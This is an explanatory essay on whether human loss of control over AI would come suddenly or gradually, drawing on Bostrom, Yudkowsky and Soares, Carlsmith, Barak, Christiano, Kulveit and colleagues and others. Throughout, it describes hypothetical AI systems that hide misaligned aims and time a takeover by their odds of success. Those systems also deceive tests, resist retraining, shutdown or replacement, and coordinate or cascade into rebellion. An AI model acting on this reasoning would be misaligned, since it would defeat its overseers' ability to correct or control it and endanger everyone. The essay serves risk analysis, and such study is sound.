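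Lost skills may be harder to restore. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled people's ability to do a task, H, on a scale from 0 to 1. If people stop using AI for the task completely, their ability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and ε, set at 0.01, is the small capacity to relearn a skill from nothing. People in the model learn faster when they already know something, so recovery from zero starts very slowly. Park and colleagues conclude that such recovery is technically possible but takes far longer than institutions plan for, with a timescale of about 1/(αε). If α is 0.1 per year, an invented value, the timescale is about 1,000 years.

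But this figure would hold only if people kept learning at their initial, very slow pace. In the equation, they learn faster as their ability returns, so they would get from zero to half of full ability in about 46 years. That is still extremely slow, but people could plan a project that takes two generations, which they couldn't do for one that continued at the initial pace.

The harder part may be keeping people from using AI for 46 years. In the full model, even a little use of AI tends to grow as long as AI is better than people at the task, so recovery would depend on political will that lasts for decades. The model is only a rough guide here, because Park and colleagues' data do not include anyone relearning a skill from near zero.

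Crossing a limit that could later rise is a point of no return only if nothing that could realistically happen would raise it in time. In the cost example, year 10 does not qualify if a shock might raise the limit in year 12. It would then be more accurate to call year 10 the date when people stop being willing to pay. People in year 10 could not be sure which it was, because they would not know whether the shock was coming.

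That date can still matter a great deal, because AI systems may keep improving while people are unwilling to act. Suppose the hard point comes in year 14. A shock in year 12 would leave two years to regain control, but a shock in year 15 would come too late, even though it would make people willing to accept a cost of 300 and the original calculation put the cost of regaining control at only about 156.

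## What could make the loss of control sudden and final?

The best-known argument that people would reach the hard point of no return suddenly begins with AI improving until some system is powerful enough to win a conflict with humanity. If that system were misaligned, it would hide its aims until it expected to succeed, and nobody could reverse the result afterwards. People would therefore find out whether such a system was safe only when it could already defeat them, and earlier tests on weaker systems would not show how it would behave then.

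Two of the central ideas come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to take and keep control over everyone else. A treacherous turn happens when an AI cooperates while weak and strikes without warning once strong enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky added that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thought that with unlimited retries, researchers would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

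Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, restated the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but that after a certain point it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

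### How a steady rise in ability becomes a sudden attack

Bostrom's story of a treacherous turn starts with ordinary accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing and a military drone firing on civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment, and it behaves more reassuringly as it gets smarter. They release it, and it turns on them. The data were accurate, but they came only from systems too weak to gain anything by attacking.

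The AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it can already defeat anyone who objects, it implants them at once. Otherwise it may hide the plan until it can.

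A commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a numerical example of the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI attacks once the chance reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attacks on day 23. This sudden change in behavior comes from the AI's rule for deciding when to act, since its abilities grew no more that day than on any other.

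Now suppose the AI waits longer, until it has a 95% chance of winning, and that this chance rises by one percentage point a day. Whether recoverability also drops suddenly depends on whether people would gain by moving first. If they could switch the AI off by surprise on any day before the attack, recoverability stays high for 94 days and collapses on day 95. But if the AI would notice the attempt and fight back, with whatever chance of winning it had by then, recoverability falls by one percentage point a day from the start, and most of it is gone before the attack.

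At one percentage point a month, that hidden decline would take almost eight years. It would be gradual erosion, even though anyone watching the AI's behaviour would see nothing wrong until the end. A patient AI always attacks suddenly, but it makes recoverability fall suddenly only if a surprise shutdown would have worked until the attack, or if the AI's abilities grow very quickly.

### Could an AI win, and keep what it won?

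The argument that some AI could defeat humanity starts with the claim that progress will not stop at the human level. *The Problem* points out that once computers can do a task at all, they have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. The comparison has limits, because AlphaZero could play huge numbers of practice games under fixed rules, and no AI can practice conquering the world that way.

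One developer's AI would also need an enormous lead. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. One participant argued that the team would not need half the world economy if it controlled the right part, such as the armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity grew 1,000-fold, and would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output if it grew 10,000-fold. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than to let it steal theirs. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

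The same discussion also covered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Critics pointed out that the Spanish brought diseases to which the locals had no immunity, and that many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and is somehow in charge when the fighting ends.

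One AI or several could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of this advantage by how many AI agents would have to seek power, and how closely together.

| Kind of advantage | What would defeat humanity | Carlsmith's view of how hard it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acts without help from other AIs | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
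| Coordination | Several agents act together, and are able to arrange it | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, without any arrangement | Harder still, because cutting communication between agents does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a long period, without any arrangement | Easier than short-term correlation, because people have time to correct each case |

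Guarding against one powerful AI may create the risk of several AIs coordinating against people. People might need a superintelligent AI to defend against a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to oversee an assistant whose work they cannot follow. These defenders and overseers may then have enough combined power to defeat humanity if they joined the AI they are supposed to restrain. Carlsmith adds that they might lack private channels for planning, and that simpler tools that people can verify could do part of the defending.

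Correlated attempts do not require a plan. A war or natural disaster might make power grabs more likely to succeed, and so lead many AI agents to attempt them at once. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in, because they want a share of the gains or fear that its capture will worsen their own position. If two agents escape from different laboratories six months apart, people may deal with one before the other escapes. They have much less chance of doing so if the gap is only a few days. Of Carlsmith's four kinds of correlation, long-term correlation therefore fits a sudden loss of control least well.

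Barak doubts that a takeover would come without warning, but he agrees that AI models could do unlimited damage, quite possibly including human extinction, if they were deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all acted maliciously at the same moment.

Rival AIs with different aims might protect people. *The Polarity Problem* compares a world with one superintelligence, which has a 10% chance of being aligned, to a world with many, of which 10% are aligned. Humanity has a better chance in the second world because it would have some powerful advocates, and even a weak party can gain influence by joining a coalition. But this assumes that alignment succeeds or fails separately for each system. If all developers use the same flawed technique, their systems will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. The chance that they are all aligned would then be 10%, which is no better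 than with one superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that any scheme in which superintelligences police one another would have to work the first time.

The claim that an AI's success would be permanent is true by definition if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, because a system that seizes power and then loses it never had one. It is less clear that the first serious attempt to seize power would come from a system that powerful. An AI might seize a data centre or paralyse a government and still be beaten within a month. Carlsmith stresses that people can learn from failures short of extinction, including takeover attempts that they catch in time.

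He also doubts that an AI has to gain the advantage at a specific moment. An attempt to take control succeeds with some probability, so there may instead be a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last.

Developers who align one superhuman system have to align a more powerful one the following year. A commenter under Barak's post described this as a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each generation of systems had a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one disaster over ten generations would be about 40%.

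### Would a misaligned AI wait?

Barak finds it unlikely that AI systems would hide their aims perfectly until the day of the takeover. They would have to succeed at deception every time, across many deployed generations, while still failing at other tasks. He expects failures to grow along the way, much as abilities do. If things end badly, he thinks people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

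Whether an AI tries to take control now or waits depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year if it were still running with the same aims. If there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace or retrain it before then, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to try now. People would probably defeat it and learn from the attempt. If the chance of being replaced or retrained is only 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so it waits.

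Replacement matters less to an AI if its successor will have the same aims. Bostrom suggests that such an AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers shut it down, believe they have learned something valuable and place more trust in the next system. Barak considers it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with later models and lie in wait on their behalf. He adds that somebody would probably detect one of these systems, since there would be many copies and several companies would release similar ones.

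The chance that at least one system acts too early and reveals the problem depends on how alike the systems are. If 300 systems each had an independent 1% chance of acting too early, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model that face the same evidence will tend to make the same decision. If they do, 300 copies are hardly more likely than one to reveal the problem.

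Early failures help only if they resemble the later danger and people respond well to them. One commenter described a case in which AIs above a certain level of ability reliably hide their deception, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the deceptive AIs that are bad at hiding it, and these may differ in important ways from the ones that are good at it. The commenter called this case relatively pessimistic but not implausible.

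Another commenter, who had worked with Barak on a paper about deceptive behaviour in AI, expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default. Companies have commercial reasons to train away whatever misbehaviour they see without fixing its cause, and the result would look like progress. Barak maintained that if people fail, they will see serious harm from deployed systems well before any system can take over, though he did not claim that people will succeed by default.

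### Do earlier tests resemble the one that matters?

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust tests run while an AI is still weak. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, compares such tests to trying out your co-worker Bob as the pretend dictator of your town before making him the real dictator of your country. The trial reveals little, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, while a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. Like the pretend dictator, a weak AI has no realistic option of taking over.

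Researchers might try to trick an AI into believing that it has this option. The commenter with the daily percentages considered a company that makes its AI overestimate its chances by five percentage points. The AI then attacks on day 18, when it believes its chance is 23% but the real chance is 18%, and people will probably stop it. The commenter did not know how the company could then make an AI hold back when its chance really is 23% or more. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such a trick works only on a gullible AI. A smarter AI that has built a real escape route, and understands it in detail, is in a different situation.

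They also doubt that reading an AI's thoughts would let researchers predict what it would do with real power. Researchers would be relying on a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more intelligent, which they could not have tested on a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear for the first time at dangerous levels of ability. One is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. He reasons that, if we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem arises about midway through the sequence of problems, so about half of them would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their developers. This is a guess from ignorance, so it gives a reason to worry but little idea of how many problems there will be.

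Barak answers that there will be many AIs like Bob, with growing responsibilities. They start with short coding tasks, move on to an intern's work and then a manager's, and might one day run a real town and later a province. He sees no single "Game Day" that separates practice from real use. He expects developers to learn at each stage which alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and does not believe that a method could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run.

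One commenter replied to the post that this misses the point. People can observe some failures and learn from them, but other failures kill the observers, and "continuous motion between those points" does not remove the need to generalise from one kind to the other. The commenter is right that gradual progress does not make the fatal kind of failure survivable. But a difference between two situations does not show that a method that works in one will fail in the other. Another commenter gave the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too.

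Carlsmith takes a similar view. He points out that buying a bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water might contain deadly poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult things the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in conditions that were safer but similar enough. In his view, much of the worry about the first critical try is a worry that people will not learn enough about AI in safer conditions, perhaps because AIs will be working to prevent it.

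How much they can learn depends partly on how many systems they get to study along the way, and for how long. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* told Barak that progress would probably be fairly continuous, but so fast that the co-author did not expect to see an AI scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centres, cause further trouble and then be caught and shut down. Barak thought steady progress more likely than an explosion, with several companies releasing models in quick succession and only modest differences between one model and the next. He agreed that a world without competition, in which a company used its best AI only internally, would be risky.

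### AI that speeds up AI research

The most likely cause of such rapid progress is that AI starts doing the research that improves AI. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this process could run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and not only through a single program that rewrites its own code, as long as each round of improvements makes the next easier.

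Faster research could give one developer the enormous lead that Christiano thought necessary. Suppose two developers each double the efficiency of their AI every year, and one is six months ahead, so its AI is about 1.4 times as efficient. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same stage six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace, and its AI is 32 times as efficient as the rival's. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's work.

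Whether research would speed up that much depends partly on economics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and computers. It measures algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. By one measure, developers can now match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about a 700th of the computing power originally used to train it.

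In their basic model, the strength of the feedback is

E = a + b × c

Here a is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside help from more capable AI. It is usually below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. A 1% rise in efficiency also makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability increases yearly progress by b%. If E is exactly 1, yearly progress grows in proportion to efficiency, so efficiency doubles at a constant rate. Each doubling takes longer than the last if E is below 1, and less time if E is above 1.

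For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and c is 0.5, then E is 0.8. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years. If AI becomes more useful for research and b rises to 1.2, E rises to 1.2 and the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months.

This is why Good's conclusion does not follow automatically. AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress, if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Limited computing power could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If a ten-week project includes nine weeks of waiting for an experiment to finish, even an infinitely fast researcher would save only one week.

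To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents. At 9% per point, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

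On these figures, AI progress was not accelerating under its own power in September 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues call the 9% a rough calculation and see ample evidence that it has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Reports from engineers may also not reflect research as a whole. Data on how much computing power companies devote to running AI systems as researchers would help settle the matter, but none were available.

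The result is also compatible with fast progress, because developers keep adding resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff at leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. More capable AI can also earn money that pays for more chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider economic feedback to be slower.

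Acceleration could also be too narrow to lead to a takeover. AI might become much better at making training more efficient, a task where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, without becoming much better at other things. Barak argues that a takeover requires several abilities, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, which AI will probably acquire at different times. A company could then have an AI that is very good at improving code but cannot win a conflict with a government.

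Finally, acceleration might start and then stop. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other part still takes as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, since AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

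Even a short spurt of progress could cause a sharp threshold, depending on when it happens. If it happens while AI is far too weak to defeat humanity, people may have years afterwards to study the improved systems. If it raises an AI's chance of winning from 10% to 90% within 80 days, people who need six months to respond will be too late, even if progress stops on day 81.

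## What could make the loss gradual, and could it still end suddenly?

People could lose control even if AI improved steadily and never attacked them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary competition would be enough to cause a gradual loss, because companies and governments would replace people with AI wherever AI did the job better. Other researchers also expect human control to weaken slowly, but think a shock would then end it quickly.

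### Six claims about why society works for people

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
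3. If the systems need people less, people have less of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

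The argument depends most on the influence that people have without trying. For example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, whether or not they care about coffee drinkers. The buyers have money mainly because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that pay would stop, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

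Governments also need people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them, but it would have much less reason if its taxes came from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people. This left people with some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on governments by doing the work they now need people for.

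Pensioners are a possible counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Voting can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But those governments still depend on the work of younger citizens, many of whom have a stake in pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tested whether voting would still protect people if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

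### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for the economy. In one, relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if people start with all of the economy's income, and their income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, they end up with only 10% of the total. AI systems make most decisions about the rest and may spend it on computing projects that people neither want nor understand.

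In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by standard measures. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive, because other customers pay more.

People who lose power only relative to their opponents would have more resources for regaining control than they do today. They may still fail, because their opponents' resources have grown much faster. They may also see little reason to try while their incomes are rising. By the time they are poor enough to revolt, they may no longer have the resources to succeed.

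### What makes it hard to go back

Competition is the simplest obstacle to regaining control. If one bank has an employee check every loan and its rivals let AI approve loans in a second, the careful bank loses customers. A bank that has already automated its loans would also lose customers if it went back alone. All the banks would have to go back together, or a government would have to make them.

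An AI workforce is also easier to expand than a human one. Training an expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Governments could at least change the rules, for example by taxing AI labour.

People may also stop learning skills before AI can replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose students expect AI to read X-rays within ten years, so few of them train as radiologists. Hospitals then have too few radiologists to do without AI, even if it turns out to be worse than the students expected.

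These pressures can spread from the economy to the state and culture. Companies can spend some of their AI profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more people with AI and earn more. AI can also give states more influence over what people read and believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

### From "harder to reverse" to "effectively irreversible"

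Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". The obstacles above make the loss harder to reverse, which is a weaker claim.

The difference depends partly on how strongly the losses reinforce one another. Suppose AI costs people 10 percentage points of their influence over society. The companies that benefit use their new wealth to change the law, which costs people another 5 points. The new law costs them a further 2.5 points, and so on. If each point lost leads to the loss of g more points in the next round, an initial loss of L grows to a total of

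L / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. Here g is 0.5, so the 10 points become 20, and people keep 80% of their influence. If g is 0.9, the 10 points become 100, and people lose everything. If g is 1 or more, any initial loss, however small, eventually leads to a total loss.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that g is above zero, but they do not estimate its value. Losses that reinforce one another could therefore stop at a bad but tolerable level.

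People might still be able to reverse a loss totalling 100 points, because the same process can also amplify gains. If g is also 0.5 for gains, a law that first restores 10 points of influence eventually restores 20. For the loss to be irreversible, something must make it harder for people to gain influence than to lose it. Lost skills could do this, because people relearn them slowly. Automated police and armies could do it too, because a government that has them no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

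Paul Christiano gave another reason in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. He imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, which together were much more powerful than humanity. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Eventually nobody could undo the change, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that opposed undoing it.

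This would be very hard to reverse if the AI workers wanted to keep their positions. If they instead obeyed their owners, they would help undo the change as soon as their owners asked. But Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment could happen without any coordinated attempt by AI to gain power, and that making each AI obey its designers would not prevent it.

Even if every AI obeys its owner, competition would stop any one company from reversing its automation alone, but a government could order all companies to do so at once. Whether the loss is irreversible then depends mostly on whether citizens can still make their government give that order. If they can, reversing a highly automated economy may be expensive but not impossible. If the government answers only to the owners of AI, citizens may have no peaceful way to reverse it. The argument about the state therefore matters more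 than the argument about jobs, although losing their jobs may weaken people's hold over the state.

### Would people notice and push back?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would find it difficult to see what was happening and organise to stop it, because the loss of control would spread between systems. For instance, people might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state first.

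This explains why an attempt might fail, but it doesn't show that it must. Companies would still have to win the political contest, and they are more likely to win late in the process, when they are richer and workers matter less. The explanation is therefore strongest if people respond slowly.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks accounts of gradual loss leave out resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the loss worse, as if people would passively watch themselves lose power. He expects some people to depend on AI companies for their living and defend them, while others lose their jobs or freedom and form a movement against them. The result could be a political conflict, with new laws, reversals or violence, rather than a smooth decline.

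Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. These cases support his claim that people resist, but not that resistance works, because he says the direct effects were often short-lived, and textile factories and threshing machines spread anyway. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

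In the calculation above, resistance lowers g. If people lose 0.9 further points for each point they have lost, but public anger restores 0.4 points, g falls from 0.9 to 0.5. An initial loss of 10 points then grows to 20 instead of 100. A fairly modest backlash, if it lasts, could therefore decide whether people keep most of their influence or none.

Jedlička's argument about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States leaves much to the market. These places may therefore adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that is "global and permanent". A country that kept its doctors and engineers in practice could help others regain those skills, but in the meantime it would have to survive competition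 with more automated countries, the same pressure that worried Kulveit and colleagues.

Jedlička grants that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He also thinks society could follow a gradual path for years before a revolt or revolution suddenly interrupts it. He calls one such break a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of a great advance in AI changes society before the advance arrives. For example, frightened voters might force a government to ban the largest AI projects years before they could produce anything dangerous.

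### How dependent are people on AI today?

Businesses are using AI more, but the available figures are little help in judging how hard it would be for them to stop. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. The survey would count a shop that writes its adverts with AI, and could stop tomorrow, the same way as a shop that could not send an invoice without AI.

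AI companies report using AI much more heavily in their own programming. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Both companies sell AI, and outsiders cannot easily check their figures.

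Even if figures for AI use are accurate, they measure the share of the work that AI does, not what people would lose by taking it back. Imagine two companies where AI writes 80% of the code. In one, experienced engineers read every line and could write it themselves, so without AI the company would slow down but carry on. In the other, the engineers have left and nobody understands the code, so without AI the company might have to close.

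A company could directly test whether going back to working without AI is becoming harder by turning off the AI tools in one department for two weeks each year and recording how much work its staff finish, how many mistakes they make and how quickly they improve. This would still miss the costs that appear only when a whole country stops using AI at once, because a single department can borrow an expert from the next office.

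### Slow damage and a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how slow damage could end in sudden collapse. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

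Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Each problem is serious, but none destroys civilisation.

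Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, which AI trading has already made unstable, collapse during the blackouts. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another and of the authorities to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

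Kasirzadeh says a "modest perturbation" could be enough to bring down a weakened society, but the example is a huge attack on the power grids of three continents, which might devastate a healthy society too. A smaller trigger, such as a blackout in one country, would have better shown the effect of the slow damage.

This also differs from gradual disempowerment because people lose the ability to rebuild their civilisation rather than the ability to control AI. Long blackouts would also switch off many of the AI systems.

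Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, citing the Covid pandemic, which spread from one region into a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that its effects would be permanent. Most economies recovered, partly because the same global connections helped people develop and deliver vaccines.

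The line in her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to represent possible "local recoveries" within a general trend towards greater fragility. A country might repair its banks or restore some trust in the news, for instance, and then fall back. The recoveries also mean that people can still undo some of the damage before the trigger.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can make recoverability fall both gradually and suddenly. Let K be the size of the largest shock that society can survive, and suppose the chance of a larger one in a given year is e^(−K). K starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 a year. If people decide to repair the damage, K rises by 0.5 a year instead, and they succeed if it gets back to 6 without a collapse.

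| Year | Largest survivable shock, K | Chance of collapse that year | Chance that a repair starting that year succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 96% |
| 6 | 3 | 5% | 88% |
| 8 | 2 | 14% | 70% |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 34% |

The last column applies only if society has not yet collapsed. Its values fall gradually because people who start later spend more years in danger before they finish the repair. But if the shock comes in year 8, their chance of success drops from 70% to zero at once. The later the shock comes, the more of their chance they have already lost to the slow damage, and the shock removes the rest.

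The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this kind of risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually held less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Individual failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and the whole system became more fragile. In the model, society likewise survives every shock smaller than K, so surviving one is weak evidence that it will survive the next.

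Vredenburgh also points out that this danger can grow even if AI stops improving. Companies and governments could keep connecting existing systems to one another for years afterwards. A pause in AI development would therefore protect much better against a superintelligent AI than against the slow damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

### A powder keg and a spark

One shock could cause a loss of control even in a rich, peaceful country whose AI systems have worked perfectly for years. Such a country could be in what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. They compare this state to sitting on a powder keg.

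People enter the state of vulnerability by giving AI more to do. A hospital might let an AI recommend which medicines to buy, then let it place the orders, then let it pay for them and choose new suppliers. Each step saves time. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to push people to give AI more and more access, and think it implausible that society will avoid this state altogether.

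The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a "pure malfunction", a fault in a system whose aims are fine. They argue that such faults could occur even if researchers solved alignment completely. But a system that is only faulty has no reason to resist repair, so it would have to do irreparable damage before anyone could fix it. A misaligned system might also resist being fixed.

Stix and colleagues suggest that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control. That could take a very long time. If the chance of a triggering event that people fail to contain is 1% a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one within a century. If it is 0.01% a year, the chance is about 1%. They do not estimate the yearly probability, so their argument shows that the danger would persist, but not how soon a loss of control would happen.

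They propose using testing, monitoring, limits on what AI can do and emergency plans to prevent a trigger from causing a loss of control for as long as society remains vulnerable. People could also end this vulnerability by taking away AI's access. That would be fairly easy soon after they granted it, but harder once the hospital had dismissed its purchasing staff. So regaining control may become harder for years before any trigger occurs, even though nothing has gone wrong.

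### When many systems fail together

In 2019, Christiano described a different route from slow loss to sudden failure. In the slow part, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, which are not quite the goals they care about. For example, an AI might raise the number of solved crimes by discouraging people from reporting the hard ones. As AI does more of the work, people find it harder to understand what is happening and to steer society.

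Meanwhile, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as people can punish misbehavior. Now and then one fails openly, as when an automated company runs off with its customers' money or a police system seizes resources to prevent anyone from shutting it down. People deal with these small failures and so prevent medium-sized ones. But as people automate more, they reach a point where they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then cause some systems to fail, and the others would have less reason to keep cooperating.

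This could happen very suddenly, as a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Jedlička cites Granovetter on why revolutions are so hard to foresee. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and each rebels once a certain number of others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, which needs 99. After a shock, the first system rebels. The second then joins it, which is enough for the third, and soon all 100 have rebelled.

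If the system that needed one other to rebel before it would join now needs two, only one system rebels after the shock, and people switch it off. This group differs from the first in only that one system, and the two behave identically before the shock. Yet people lose control of the first group completely and have only a minor incident with the second.

One critic of Christiano's account objected that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and would therefore police the others. This could prevent some failures. But a bank's largest depositors also want it to survive, and they still withdraw their money once they expect everyone else to. Similarly, the influential AI systems would reliably police the others only as long as they expected the existing order to last.

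Another critic thought that a partial loss of control would not last long. On this view, if people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to align AI better and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

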